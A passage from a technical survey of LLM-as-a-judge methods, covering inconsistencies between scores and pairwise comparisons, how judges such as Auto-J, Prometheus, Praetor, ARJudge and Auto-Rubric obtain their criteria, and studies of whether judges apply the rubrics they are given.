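Wang and colleagues trace the conflicts to information that whole-number scores discard. If a judge's probabilities slightly favour one answer but both answers get a 4, the scores hide a difference that a comparison can still detect. Most of the inconsistencies within comparisons involve ties, and many of those ties are really verdicts that conflicted when the answers were swapped.

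Some contradictions between ties may not be mistakes. Suppose three answers have true qualities of 4.0, 4.3 and 4.6, and the judge can detect only differences of at least 0.5. It will call the first two equal and the last two equal, but correctly prefer the third to the first.

For scores, the remedy is to have the judge use a 100-point scale, average over the probabilities and convert the result to the original scale. For comparisons, it is to add the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict:

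m(v) = p₁(v) + p₂(v)

Here v is "A wins", "B wins" or "tie", and p₁ and p₂ are its probabilities in the two orders. Suppose the judge gives A, B and a tie probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 in one order, and 0.35, 0.50 and 0.15 in the other. The usual procedure records a tie because the two orders have different winners. Adding the two probabilities for each verdict gives 0.95 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.25 for a tie, so A wins.

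The table shows results for four prompted judges. Conflicts are measured over pairs of answers. The last two columns give the share of four-answer sets with a cycle or a contradiction between ties.

| Judge | Conflicts: usual method | Conflicts: TrustJudge | Inconsistent sets: usual method | Inconsistent sets: TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% | 32.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 3.8% |
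| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% | 7.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% | 11.7% | 2.8% |

Most of the reduction in conflicts comes from averaging. G-Eval's older averaging method already lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's conflict rate to 15.8%. Part of the improvement also comes from how conflicts are defined. A pair counts as a conflict if the two scores are equal but the comparison has a winner, so breaking the tie at random would remove the conflict half the time.

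The verdicts on pairs also matched the human-checked labels more often, by 1.2 to 6.9 points. A tie counts as wrong whenever the label has a winner, so producing fewer ties can also raise this agreement.

None of these judges had special training for evaluation. Training for another purpose can make the conflicts worse. Wang and colleagues found conflicts in 58.8% of pairs with a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, about twice the rate of the ordinary version. TrustJudge reduced this only to 49.3%.

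The evidence on cycles is more encouraging for fine-tuned judges. Kim and colleagues checked how often a judge that preferred B to A and C to B also preferred C to A. The smaller Prometheus 2 did so 97.6% of the time, compared with 87.1% for Mistral-7B before fine-tuning. However, the test answers resembled Prometheus 2's training data, and the model doesn't allow ties, which were the main source of inconsistency in the other study.

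### Winners that change from run to run

When a judge gives two answers nearly equal scores but picks a winner when comparing them, the choice may reflect a real difference that the scores don't show, or it may be a guess. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested how stable such winners are by repeating the same evaluations. For each of 29 requests, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two strong answers 50 times and scored each answer separately 50 times.

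The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The average scores of the two answers in a pair typically differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Both judges still picked winners, and on average about 14% of a pair's runs gave a verdict that differed from the pair's most common one. That share was above 20% for more than a quarter of the requests.

The instability was concentrated in certain requests. On 14 of the 29, 2.9% of runs departed from the usual verdict, compared with an average of 23.6% on the other 15. Where the same answer won consistently, the verdicts may reflect real differences that scores near the top of the scale cannot show. Inconsistent verdicts are closer to guesses, though position bias may explain some of the changes, since the order of the answers also varied between runs.

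Yagubyan concludes that comparisons can make weak or non-existent differences look decisive. The statistical support for this is limited because the test of the scores checked whether one set of answers was better overall, so differences in opposite directions on individual requests could cancel out.

Single scores were unreliable too. Random variation between runs accounted for 45% of the variance in scores, and a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points. If one answer scores 8 and another scores 9 in single runs, that is therefore weak evidence that the second is better.

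Repeating a comparison makes the verdict more reliable, but close pairs can need many runs. A majority vote over 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time on average, while the less stable requests needed 15 runs to reach even 90% agreement. Always taking the most probable token cut the share of unusual verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The study covers only these two prompted judges. It deliberately uses close pairs, so most evaluations should be more stable.

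### From scores to comparisons

A program can turn two separate scores into a comparison by choosing the answer with the higher score. For large groups this takes far fewer judgments, since 20 answers need 20 scores but 190 comparisons, or 380 with each pair in both orders. It also rules out cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because numbers always have an order. The main drawback is that it misses small differences between answers that get the same score.

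Kim and colleagues measured how much accuracy judges lose when they score each answer instead of comparing two directly, using MT-Bench pairs for which people had chosen a winner. The smaller Prometheus 2 picked that winner in 70.8% of direct comparisons but gave it the higher score only 63.2% of the time. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 68.0% on the same pairs and from 83.1% to 54.3% on Auto-J's test set. Equal scores counted as wrong, so the scoring errors include ties as well as reversals. Giving ties half credit, or averaging the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, would narrow the gap.

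### From comparisons to scores

A comparison doesn't show how good the winner is. Answer B would beat a reply that dated the Eiffel Tower to 1799, even though B's own date is also wrong. Bradley-Terry strengths have the same limit because they are relative to the other answers in the set.

One way around this is to train a scoring judge on comparisons. The scoring version of *J1* rates the two answers of a pair separately from 0 to 10, and receives a reward if the better answer gets the higher score. This uses preference labels, which are easier to collect than scores. But scores of 9 and 8 receive the same reward as 3 and 1, so the reward doesn't determine what level of quality a score of 7 should represent.

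Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton (2025), in *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too*, compare each answer with samples of known rank instead. To judge a summary, for example, they first ask a model for the worst and best possible summaries of the same article, then for versions in between, until there are five. The judge compares the new summary with each sample i, and its score is

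s = Σ i · (p(better | i) − p(worse | i))

If Answer A is certainly better than samples 1 to 4 and similar to sample 5, its score is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. If Answer B is better than samples 1 and 2, similar to sample 3 and worse than samples 4 and 5, its score is 1 + 2 − 4 − 5 = −6. Scores can range from −15 to 15.

With Llama-3 8B as the judge, the method had an average Spearman correlation of 0.37 with human ratings of summaries, compared with 0.34 for ordinary scoring and 0.36 for PairS, a method based on comparisons. On stories, it reached 0.43, compared with 0.25 for ordinary scoring and 0.30 for PairS. On dialogue, PairS did better, reaching 0.49 while the method reached 0.46.

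The correlation on summaries fell to 0.09 when the judge gave a single sampled verdict per comparison instead of probabilities. Adding more samples for comparison made less difference, raising the correlation from 0.35 with two samples to 0.38 with nine. Using five samples still requires five comparisons for every answer, and each article and quality needs a new set of samples.

Lawrence and colleagues want scores that can support a pass mark. Their test measures how well the method ranks different answers to the same source text, then averages these correlations across texts. A pass mark also requires sample 3 for one article to be about as good as sample 3 for another, but the test doesn't measure this.

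### From error lists to totals

Adding up the penalties in an error list discards information, and so does reporting only which of two totals is better. Under the standard MQM weights, a total of −5 could mean one major error or five minor ones, and the winner of a comparison could have either set of errors.

The weights can also decide the winner. Suppose one translation has a single major error and another has six minor ones. If a major error deducts 5 points and a minor one deducts 1, the totals are −5 and −6, so the first translation wins. If a medical publisher deducts 10 points for a major error instead, the second wins. A developer can recalculate both totals from saved lists of errors, but must run the judge again if only the totals were saved.

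## Where a judge's criteria come from

Every verdict depends on some idea of what makes an answer good. That idea can come from fixed, implicit or explicit criteria.

### Fixed, implicit and explicit criteria

The table shows how each kind of criteria could affect the Eiffel Tower comparison.

| Criteria | What the judge reads besides the request and the answers | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The same list every time, such as accuracy, relevance and detail | Answer A, if the wrong year outweighs B's extra detail |
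| Implicit | Nothing | Answer A if the training verdicts punished factual errors, Answer B if they rewarded a warm tone |
| Explicit | "Factual accuracy" | Answer A |
| Explicit | "Warmth towards the reader" | Answer B |

When a judge's criteria are implicit, users can only guess them from its verdicts and critiques. Users can see explicit criteria and easily change them, but the judge doesn't always follow them.

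The distinction between fixed and implicit criteria can be unclear, as PandaLM's two labels in the survey by Gao and colleagues show. Gao and colleagues consider a single set of criteria unsuitable for judges that handle many kinds of task. The next two judges both use varying criteria, but only one has them in its input.

### Auto-J: criteria for the teacher only

*Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (2023) introduces Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter judge trained from Llama 2. To build it, Li, Sun and colleagues defined 58 scenarios, such as writing a cooking recipe or correcting code, and wrote 332 criteria for them by hand. The "planning" scenario has 12 criteria: four on content (clarity, feasibility, creativity and thoroughness), two on format, and six general ones shared with other scenarios, such as accuracy and harmlessness.

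They made the comparison data in four steps:

1. They collected requests from public datasets, each with two answers and a human verdict on which was better.
2. They sorted the requests into scenarios, mostly with a classifier they had trained. It was right on about 73% of its test requests, so some cases probably got criteria meant for another kind of task.
3. GPT-4 compared the answers with the scenario's criteria in its prompt. It had to name only the criteria that separated the two answers, add any other factors that mattered for the request, and give a verdict.
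4. They discarded every case in which GPT-4 disagreed with the human verdict.

This left 3,436 comparisons, to which they added 960 single answers with ratings. Giving GPT-4 the criteria made its critiques of single answers worse, because it followed the list too closely. GPT-4 therefore wrote one critique with the criteria and one without, then merged the two and gave a rating from 1 to 10.

In early trials, Li and colleagues also put the criteria in Auto-J's own input. Judges trained this way performed poorly and often just paraphrased the criteria. The paper gives no figures for these trials. The researchers then removed the criteria from the input but kept GPT-4's evaluations as the text to imitate. If y is an evaluation, q the request, A the answers and c the criteria, GPT-4 produced y from

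p(y | q, A, c)

and Auto-J learns to produce it from

p(y | q, A)

This can work because the criteria depend only on the kind of request. A judge that recognises a request for a plan can learn the criteria GPT-4 usually applies to plans.

The criteria reappear in the trained judge's critiques. For example, when Auto-J compared two emails telling a family about Thanksgiving flights, it discussed purpose, tone, body, personalisation and richness of information, although its input listed none of these. It also praised the winning email for giving the travel dates, although both emails gave them.

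Auto-J agreed with people on 55.0% of 1,392 test comparisons, compared with 29.8% for the chat model it was trained from. Ties were allowed, and a verdict counted only if it was right with the responses in both orders. A version trained to output verdicts without critiques did just as well, even though its training data contained no critiques that discussed the criteria. The filtering in the fourth step helps to explain this, because it kept only comparisons whose verdict matched the one people had already given. The criteria could therefore influence which comparisons remained but not which response won. In comparisons, their main effect was probably on the critiques.

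### Prometheus: a rubric in every input

Kim and colleagues wanted users to be able to choose the criterion, such as whether a reply is formal enough to send to a boss. The original Prometheus therefore reads a rubric with every case. They built its training data in three steps:

1. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics, each for a single criterion.
2. GPT-4 read four of these at a time and invented a new one. It also paraphrased the new rubrics, so that the judge would not depend on particular wording. After ten rounds there were 1,000 rubrics.
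3. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 requests, each with a reference answer that deserved a 5, and then the five graded answers to each request, with critiques. That gave 20,000 requests and 100,000 graded answers.

GPT-4 had to make each answer as long as the reference answer, so that the judge could not learn to predict the score from length.

The input template contains a description of the task, the request, the answer, the reference answer and the rubric, in that order. The task description tells the judge to apply the rubric strictly and not to evaluate the answer in general. A rubric for friendliness might read:

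- **Criterion:** Is the answer warm towards the reader?
- **Score 1:** The answer is cold or rude.
- **Score 2:** The answer is neutral and says nothing to the reader.
- **Score 3:** The answer is polite but impersonal.
- **Score 4:** The answer is friendly in places.
- **Score 5:** The answer is friendly throughout and takes an interest in the reader.

With this rubric, Answer A might get a 2 and Answer B a 5. A rubric for accuracy could reverse the scores, even with the same judge.

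In one of the paper's examples, the request was to explain photosynthesis to a middle school student, and the rubric's single criterion was whether a non-expert could understand the answer. The answer described the process but used terms such as "biochemical reaction" and "chloroplasts". Prometheus and GPT-4 both gave it a 3.

Kim and colleagues retrained the 7-billion-parameter version with one part missing each time to measure what each part contributed. The table shows Pearson correlations. In the first two columns, the test cases came from the same process as the training data, and the correct score was the one GPT-4 had aimed for when it wrote the answer. The last column uses real models' answers to Vicuna Bench questions, judged with hand-written rubrics, and takes GPT-4's scores as the standard.

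| Version of Prometheus (7B) | Rubrics seen in training | Unseen rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Without the rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Without the critique | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| Without the reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Removing the rubric lowered the correlation by 0.102 on unseen rubrics and on Vicuna Bench, but by 0.023 on rubrics seen in training. GPT-4 wrote each request to suit its rubric, so a judge that has trained on a rubric can probably guess from the request which criterion applies. That guess is harder with a new rubric. The reference answer mattered more than the rubric in all three cases.

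Kim and colleagues also tested whether a judge needs so many rubrics. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 30,000 graded answers from FLASK, a dataset that uses the same 12 broad criteria throughout, including factuality, readability and conciseness. On unseen rubrics, this model reached a correlation of 0.454, barely above its 0.450 before this training. Prometheus at the same size reached 0.860.

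The number of rubrics doesn't explain all of this gap. The 12-rubric model was trained on less than a third as many cases, which contained different requests, and the test resembled Prometheus's training data. On MT-Bench questions with hand-written rubrics, the gap was much smaller, at 0.417 against 0.473, while the untrained model scored −0.020. Training on 12 broad criteria can therefore help a judge apply new ones, though the benefit depends heavily on the test.

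### Praetor: criteria are optional

Users don't always have a rubric ready. *Praetor* (Leng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter judge that can use criteria from the input or write its own. The judge works in Chinese and English, and can score answers or compare them.

The training set has about 947,000 evaluation cases. A language model wrote separate criteria for each request, and a second model checked whether they were relevant. If they were not, the first model tried again. The criteria prioritize following the request, then correct facts and logic, then style, so the wrong year in Answer B should outweigh its friendly tone.

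Leng and colleagues wrote criteria for each request because two requests of the same type can need different standards. For example, an article about trends in AI has to be factually correct, while a poem may exaggerate or invent. If all writing tasks shared one list of criteria, a judge would check both for factual correctness.

For each training case, they chose one of four layouts with equal probability:

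| Input, besides the request and the answers | Output |
|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | Critique and verdict |
| Criteria | Critique and verdict |
| Reference answer | Criteria, critique and verdict |
| Nothing | Criteria, critique and verdict |

When the input has no criteria, Praetor writes its own before its critique, so the user can check the standard behind the verdict, whereas a user of Auto-J can only infer the standard from the factors mentioned in its critique.

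On the Chinese test AlignBench, training raised the correlation between Praetor's scores and the labels from 0.68 to 0.81 when the input included criteria, and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it did not. The two results are not comparable, because the first covers scores for separate qualities and the second covers one overall score. The labels are scores on which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5 agreed. DeepSeek-V2.5 also wrote some of the training critiques, which may have favoured Praetor.

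The researchers then replaced the separate criteria with one shared set for each type of task and retrained the judge. Its average correlation across the scoring tests fell from 0.76 to 0.73, and its agreement with the labels in comparisons fell from 65.7% to 63.4%.

### Why Auto-J and Prometheus reached opposite conclusions

Li and colleagues found that putting criteria in the input made their judge worse, while Kim and colleagues found that their judge got worse without them. Gao and colleagues point out the disagreement but don't resolve it. Li's and Kim's projects differed in several ways, and Praetor is a useful third case.

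| | Auto-J | Prometheus | Praetor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cases | 4,396 | 100,000 | About 947,000 |
| Sets of criteria | 58 | 1,000 | One for each request |
| Criteria in a set | Several, 12 for planning | One | Several |
| Effect of putting criteria in the input | Poor performance and paraphrasing | Higher correlation | Not tested separately |

Auto-J may have had too few training cases to learn how to apply a long list of criteria. Praetor learned to work with several criteria at once using more than 200 times as many cases as Auto-J, but it also had a newer base model, so its success can't be credited to data size alone. More data also doesn't guarantee success, since the model trained on FLASK had about seven times as many cases as Auto-J and still made almost no progress on Prometheus's unseen rubrics.

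Praetor's experiment with shared criteria is the best evidence here on whether variety in the criteria matters, because the training cases stayed the same. It suggests that more varied criteria help modestly, although the separate criteria were also more relevant to each request. But the version with shared criteria still worked well, so a lack of variety is unlikely to explain Auto-J's failure by itself.

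Prometheus had an easier task because each input contained a single criterion. Praetor shows that a judge can learn to use a long list of criteria. Such a list could still be too much for a judge with only 4,396 training cases, but neither team tested this.

The wording of the training critiques may also have mattered. Kim and colleagues told GPT-4 not to copy the rubric into its critiques. Auto-J's comparison critiques go through the criteria by name, so a judge given the same criteria in its input could reduce its training loss by copying them. That would fit the paraphrasing Li and colleagues saw, but they did not test this explanation.

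The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two judges needed criteria for different purposes. Auto-J predicts which answer people prefer overall, and its criteria depend only on the type of request. If c can be worked out from q, then for the verdict v

p(v | q, A, c) = p(v | q, A)

and adding c to the input gives the judge no new information. Prometheus has to predict a score for a criterion that the user chooses. The Eiffel Tower request doesn't reveal whether the user cares about accuracy or warmth, so a judge without the rubric has to guess.

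A judge that applies criteria chosen by the user therefore needs those criteria in its input, and Prometheus's results on unseen rubrics support this. The reason for Auto-J's early failure remains uncertain. Finding it would require training the same model with and without criteria while changing one factor at a time: the number of cases, the variety of the criteria or the length of the list.

### ARJudge: a judge that writes its own questions

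ARJudge also works out its criteria from the request, but it writes them as questions and answers each one separately. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Multi-Faceted Evaluation*, a different team from InstructScore's, built it from two copies of Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the first copy, the Analyzer, and left the second, the Refiner, unchanged. The two work in three stages:

1. The Analyzer reads the request and writes a few questions that a good answer should satisfy.
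2. It compares the two answers on each question, either in words or by writing a short Python program.
3. The Refiner reviews these analyses against the request and picks the better answer.

For the Eiffel Tower request, the Analyzer's criteria might be whether the answer gives the right year and height. If the user had also asked for no more than ten words, the Analyzer could write a program to count the words in each answer (6 in Answer A and 27 in Answer B). A correct program avoids the counting mistakes that language models often make.

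In one of the paper's examples, a user wanted a cover letter that referred to every bullet point in a job description. The Analyzer wrote a program to check this. The program reported that one letter covered half of the points and the other covered none.

The Analyzer was trained on about 25,000 examples based on requests from Auto-J's data. About 7,700 taught it to write questions, 11,000 to analyse answers in words and 6,000 to write programs. GPT-4o wrote the questions and analyses, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the programs.

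The table shows accuracy averaged over both orders of the answers. LLMBar, one of the five tests, pairs a better answer with a worse one that has misleadingly appealing qualities, such as a more engaging tone.

| Judge | Average of five tests | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
| ARJudge | 77.7% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 72.5% | 52.6% |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 68.7% | 41.5% |
| Auto-J (13B) | 67.5% | 27.8% |
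| GPT-4o, prompted | 80.4% | 79.8% |

ARJudge's lead over the older judges partly reflects its newer base model, since prompted Qwen2.5-7B also beats them on average. Prompted Qwen2.5-7B is a fairer baseline, and ARJudge's largest gain over it is on LLMBar.

The questions' contribution to the gain is less clear. When Xu and colleagues replaced the Analyzer with an untrained model that also wrote questions, the average fell to 70.0%. Removing the questions lowered it further to 68.8%, so they added about one point for the untrained model. On LLMBar, however, accuracy was slightly higher without them. The researchers did not train an Analyzer without questions, so the benefit for the finished judge is unknown.

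Asking more questions improved ARJudge's accuracy on most tests. Accuracy was highest when the Analyzer wrote four or five rounds of questions and the Refiner considered all the analyses together. On LLMBar, extra rounds made little difference or lowered accuracy. ARJudge works only for comparisons because it was not trained or calibrated to score single answers.

### Auto-Rubric: criteria inferred from preferences

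Auto-J, Prometheus, Praetor and ARJudge all learned from criteria that a person or a model had written for a task. Auto-Rubric, the method in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025), instead starts from people's choices and searches for written criteria that explain them. Its judge needs no fine-tuning.

For each pair of answers, a language model proposes criteria that could explain why one answer won. A judge then compares the answers using those criteria. If the judge picks the wrong winner, the model revises the criteria and the judge compares the answers again, up to a set number of times.

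This produces many criteria that overlap. To choose a smaller set R, a program represents each criterion as a vector, so that criteria with similar meanings point in similar directions. It then looks for the set with the highest coding rate:

C(R) = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε² |R|))

Here the columns of E are the vectors, |R| is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix and ε is a tolerance the researchers set. The rate is higher when the vectors point in different directions. With vectors of length 1, natural logarithms and ε² = 0.5, a single criterion has a rate of ½ ln 3 ≈ 0.55. Adding a duplicate leaves the rate at 0.55, while adding an unrelated criterion, whose vector is at a right angle to the first, raises it to ½ ln 4 ≈ 0.69. At each step, the program adds the criterion with the largest gain, and it stops when the gain becomes too small.

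The process settled on about 60 criteria, grouped under five headings, after 70 pairs. Prompted with these criteria, Qwen3-8B scored 80.91% on RewardBench2, a test of how well judges recognise the better answer, which was 6.54 points higher than without them. A reward model trained from Qwen3-8B on 26 million preference pairs scored 78.20%.

Xie and colleagues describe this as using about 370,000 times less data, but that figure counts only the preference pairs. Qwen3-8B could already judge answers without criteria, and most of its 80.91% comes from that ability. The 70 pairs improved the score by 6.54 points.

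The check on each pair also has a weakness, since a bad criterion can pass it. If people prefer Answer A, which has the correct year and is also shorter than Answer B, then "prefer the answer with the correct year" and "prefer the shorter answer" would both pass. The coding rate doesn't remove the second criterion, because it measures how different the criteria are, not whether they are right. But a person can find a bad criterion and delete it, because the criteria are in plain language.

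Auto-Rubric's criteria appear explicitly in the judge's input, but the same set applies to every request. A user who cares mainly about warmth would have to edit the list or collect preferences that reflect that priority.

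## Whether judges apply the criteria they are given

A judge can be given a rubric and still return a verdict that doesn't follow from it. When asked to score only the grammar of Answer B, it might deduct points for the wrong year or give the score it would have given for overall quality. If the rubric lists accuracy and warmth but not which matters more, the judge has to choose its own weighting. If the rubric never mentions dates, even a judge that follows it perfectly won't deduct points for the incorrect date of 1899.

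### Confusing one criterion with another

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, noticed that GPT-3.5's scores for different qualities of a summary, such as fluency and relevance, were much more strongly correlated than people's scores. To investigate, they drew on about 300 papers to define 11 qualities and designed 18 ways to damage a text, each meant to lower one quality and any broader quality that includes it. GPT-4 applied all 18 to 1,000 texts, and 40 annotators checked the expected effects on a sample.

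The table shows how many points GPT-3.5's average score fell after four kinds of damage. A judge that scored each criterion separately would show large drops only on the diagonal.

| Damage | Grammaticality | Coherence | Simplicity | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Uncommon phrases | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
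| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 3.68 |

A factual conflict cost a text 2.78 points for grammar, while putting its sentences in the wrong order barely lowered its coherence score.

GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at noticing damage relevant to the criterion, but worse at ignoring irrelevant damage. The original Prometheus, the only fine-tuned judge in the test, did worst on both counts and hardly distinguished between the criteria. Hu and colleagues suggest that its small size and its training data from GPT-4 may explain this.

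Telling the judges to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. The judges were still oversensitive to grammar and contradictions even when the researchers left the criterion blank, so a badly worded definition was not the cause.

Human graders have a similar weakness, the halo effect, in which an overall impression of an essay influences the score for each quality. The audit *LLM Judges as Raters* measured it in 12 prompted judges from 2024 to 2026. When the judges and two human raters scored the same essays, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two humans. An initial comparison had suggested that the judges' halo was at least as strong as that of trained raters, but in that comparison the judges and the people had scored different sets of essays. The audit didn't include any fine-tuned judges, so it doesn't show whether they have improved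 on Prometheus.

### Scoring general quality instead

A judge that ignores the criterion can still agree with people fairly well, because good answers tend to be good in several ways. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, measured how much the instructions add by giving judges increasing detail:

1. **No instructions.** The score is the text's perplexity, a measure of how predictable the model finds the wording.
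2. **General quality.** The judge rates the text from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good).
3. **Named criterion.** The judge also gets the name of a criterion, such as "logicality".
4. **Full rubric.** The judge gets a definition of the criterion and a description of each score.

The test used human ratings on 34 criteria from eight datasets. The table shows Pearson correlations with those ratings.

| Judge | No instructions | General quality | Named criterion | Full rubric |
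|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | not tested | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not tested | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Mistral | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |
| Prometheus 2 | 0.333 | not reported | not reported | 0.266 |

For the six prompted judges, naming the criterion raised the average correlation by 0.037, and the rest of the rubric added only 0.017. Prometheus 2, the fine-tuned judge, agreed with people less when it applied the full rubric than when Murugadoss and colleagues used its perplexity instead. It performed so poorly with the two shorter prompts, which don't match its training format, that the researchers left those results out.

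The gain from a rubric varied around these averages, depending on the task. On news summaries, replacing the general prompt with the full rubric raised the correlation only from 0.345 to 0.376. On Hanna, a set of stories rated for qualities such as surprise and empathy, it rose from 0.232 to 0.318, and on another set of stories from 0.193 to 0.340. A rubric probably helps most when the criterion differs from what the judge would reward anyway. That would also explain why Prometheus's performance fell more without its rubric, because the criterion in its tests varied from case to case.

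*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) edits a text and checks whether the verdict changes when it should. The seven judges tested scored 0.945 for ignoring irrelevant changes but only 0.319 for responding to changes in the quality they were supposed to judge. They tended to respond when a claim was made broader, but not when it was stated more firmly. A simple model using only surface features reproduced 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench, so agreement with people is weak evidence that a judge has applied a particular criterion.

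### Rubrics that do not settle a winner

Even a judge that scores every criterion correctly may have no basis for choosing between two answers. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get to campus. Response A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions the cost, while Response B makes one short recommendation. The rubric has four pass-or-fail criteria and no weights.

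| Criterion | Passed by | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Chooses one option | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Response A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting, and Response B wins by the same margin under the second. In general, let xₖ be 1 if A is better on criterion k, −1 if B is better and 0 if they are equal, and let wₖ be the weight. A's lead is

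Σ wₖxₖ

which is 0.40 in the first case and −0.40 in the second. The rubric supports a winner only if this sum has the same sign under every weighting it allows. Pan and colleagues call it "silent value completion" when a judge names a winner without stating the extra assumption it needs.

A strict Pareto rule uses no weights. An answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer is better on some criterion, the judge must report that the rubric does not determine a winner. Under this rule, a rubric that listed accuracy and warmth would leave the Eiffel Tower pair undecided.

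TradeoffBench tests whether judges follow the Pareto rule. It has 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks such as unit conversion. In 1,345 of the pairs, each answer is better than the other on at least one of five criteria. The judges received the correct result for every criterion, so they couldn't misread the answers. Their instructions explained the rule and prohibited weighting the criteria or deciding by majority vote.

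Six open models, run without extended reasoning, were right on every pair that had a clear winner or equal results. On the conflicting pairs, they still named a winner in 9% (Mistral Small 24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B) of cases. The researchers then swapped the order of the answers, and in all 577 cases where a judge picked the same answer both times, that answer was better on more criteria. These choices matched the majority vote that the instructions had prohibited.

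Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem. Three models that used it broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicting results. But these judges were again given the result on each criterion and an explicit rule. When GPT-6.1-sol read the answers itself and had no rule for trade-offs, it named a winner in 176 of 400 conflicting cases, and in 119 of those 176 it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. With the Pareto rule in its prompt, it named no winners.

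The rule helps less when people and the judge disagree about how the answers score on each criterion. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-sol on 23 pairs of ordinary chatbot answers for which four people agreed that the criteria conflicted. With the Pareto rule in its prompt, the model still named a winner in 16 of 45 judgments. In those cases it had applied the rule correctly to its own criterion scores, which contained no conflict.

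The same difficulty arises between people. When the researchers applied the rule to a person's own criterion scores, the result contradicted that person's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 cases. When they applied it to the average scores of three other people, the result contradicted the person's choice in 28.8%.

One remedy is to state which weightings are acceptable. On a dataset with four criteria, limiting each criterion's weight to between 0.2 and 0.4 settled another 2.5% of all pairs. The winners of these pairs contradicted people's choices 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for pairs that the Pareto rule settled alone.

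All the judges in these tests were prompted rather than fine-tuned, and the TradeoffBench tasks are artificial, so the rates don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. The gap in the rubric would affect a fine-tuned judge just as much. Prometheus 2 must pick a winner in every comparison, so it can't flag cases where the rubric doesn't determine one. A developer can avoid this problem by having a judge score each criterion and a program make the final decision.

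### Criteria missing from the rubric

According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), listing criteria allows a judge to ignore everything that is not on the list. The survey reports that rubrics improve accuracy on ordinary cases but reduce it on cases designed to mislead the judge.

In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) found that more criteria were lost in choosing which ones to keep than in failing to propose them. They studied the checks that lawyers and analysts make before a company merger or a major contract. For each task, GPT-5.6-sol read the instructions and documents and proposed criteria, which the researchers compared with a rubric written by senior professionals. One rubric, for example, requires the summary to state a total contract value of $43.2 million.

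The model searched the documents in several ways, for example by going through contract clauses or by following one company's name across files. This produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria for each of four test tasks, which together covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria. Adding a new way of searching raised coverage by 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more candidates in the existing ways raised it by at most 1.5.

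A rubric with hundreds of criteria is impractical, so a program ranked the candidates without seeing the experts' rubric. The table compares its selection with that of a second program, which saw the experts' rubric and always added the candidate that covered the most remaining criteria.

| Criteria kept | Covered without seeing the experts' rubric | Covered when selecting with it |
|---|---|---|
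| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 100 | 53.1% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

With 60 criteria, the ranking lost 52.7 percentage points of coverage that the candidates already contained. But it is a weak method, because it gives each candidate a score for its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours:

s(c) = ⅕ Σ cos(c, c′)

where c and c′ are vectors that represent the candidates' meanings. The formula favours requirements that the model proposed repeatedly, so near-duplicates can fill the list while a rare but important check falls to the bottom. Auto-Rubric's coding rate does the opposite and rewards criteria that differ from those already chosen. A better selector might close much of the gap, although no practical one can see the experts' rubric in advance.

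The study covers four tasks in one field. GPT-5.6-sol also decided whether its own criteria matched the experts', and no human checked its decisions. The study didn't test any judge on the resulting rubrics. Still, the problem applies to both prompted and fine-tuned judges, since neither can be expected to apply a requirement it wasn't given.

### RULERS: a fixed checklist with evidence

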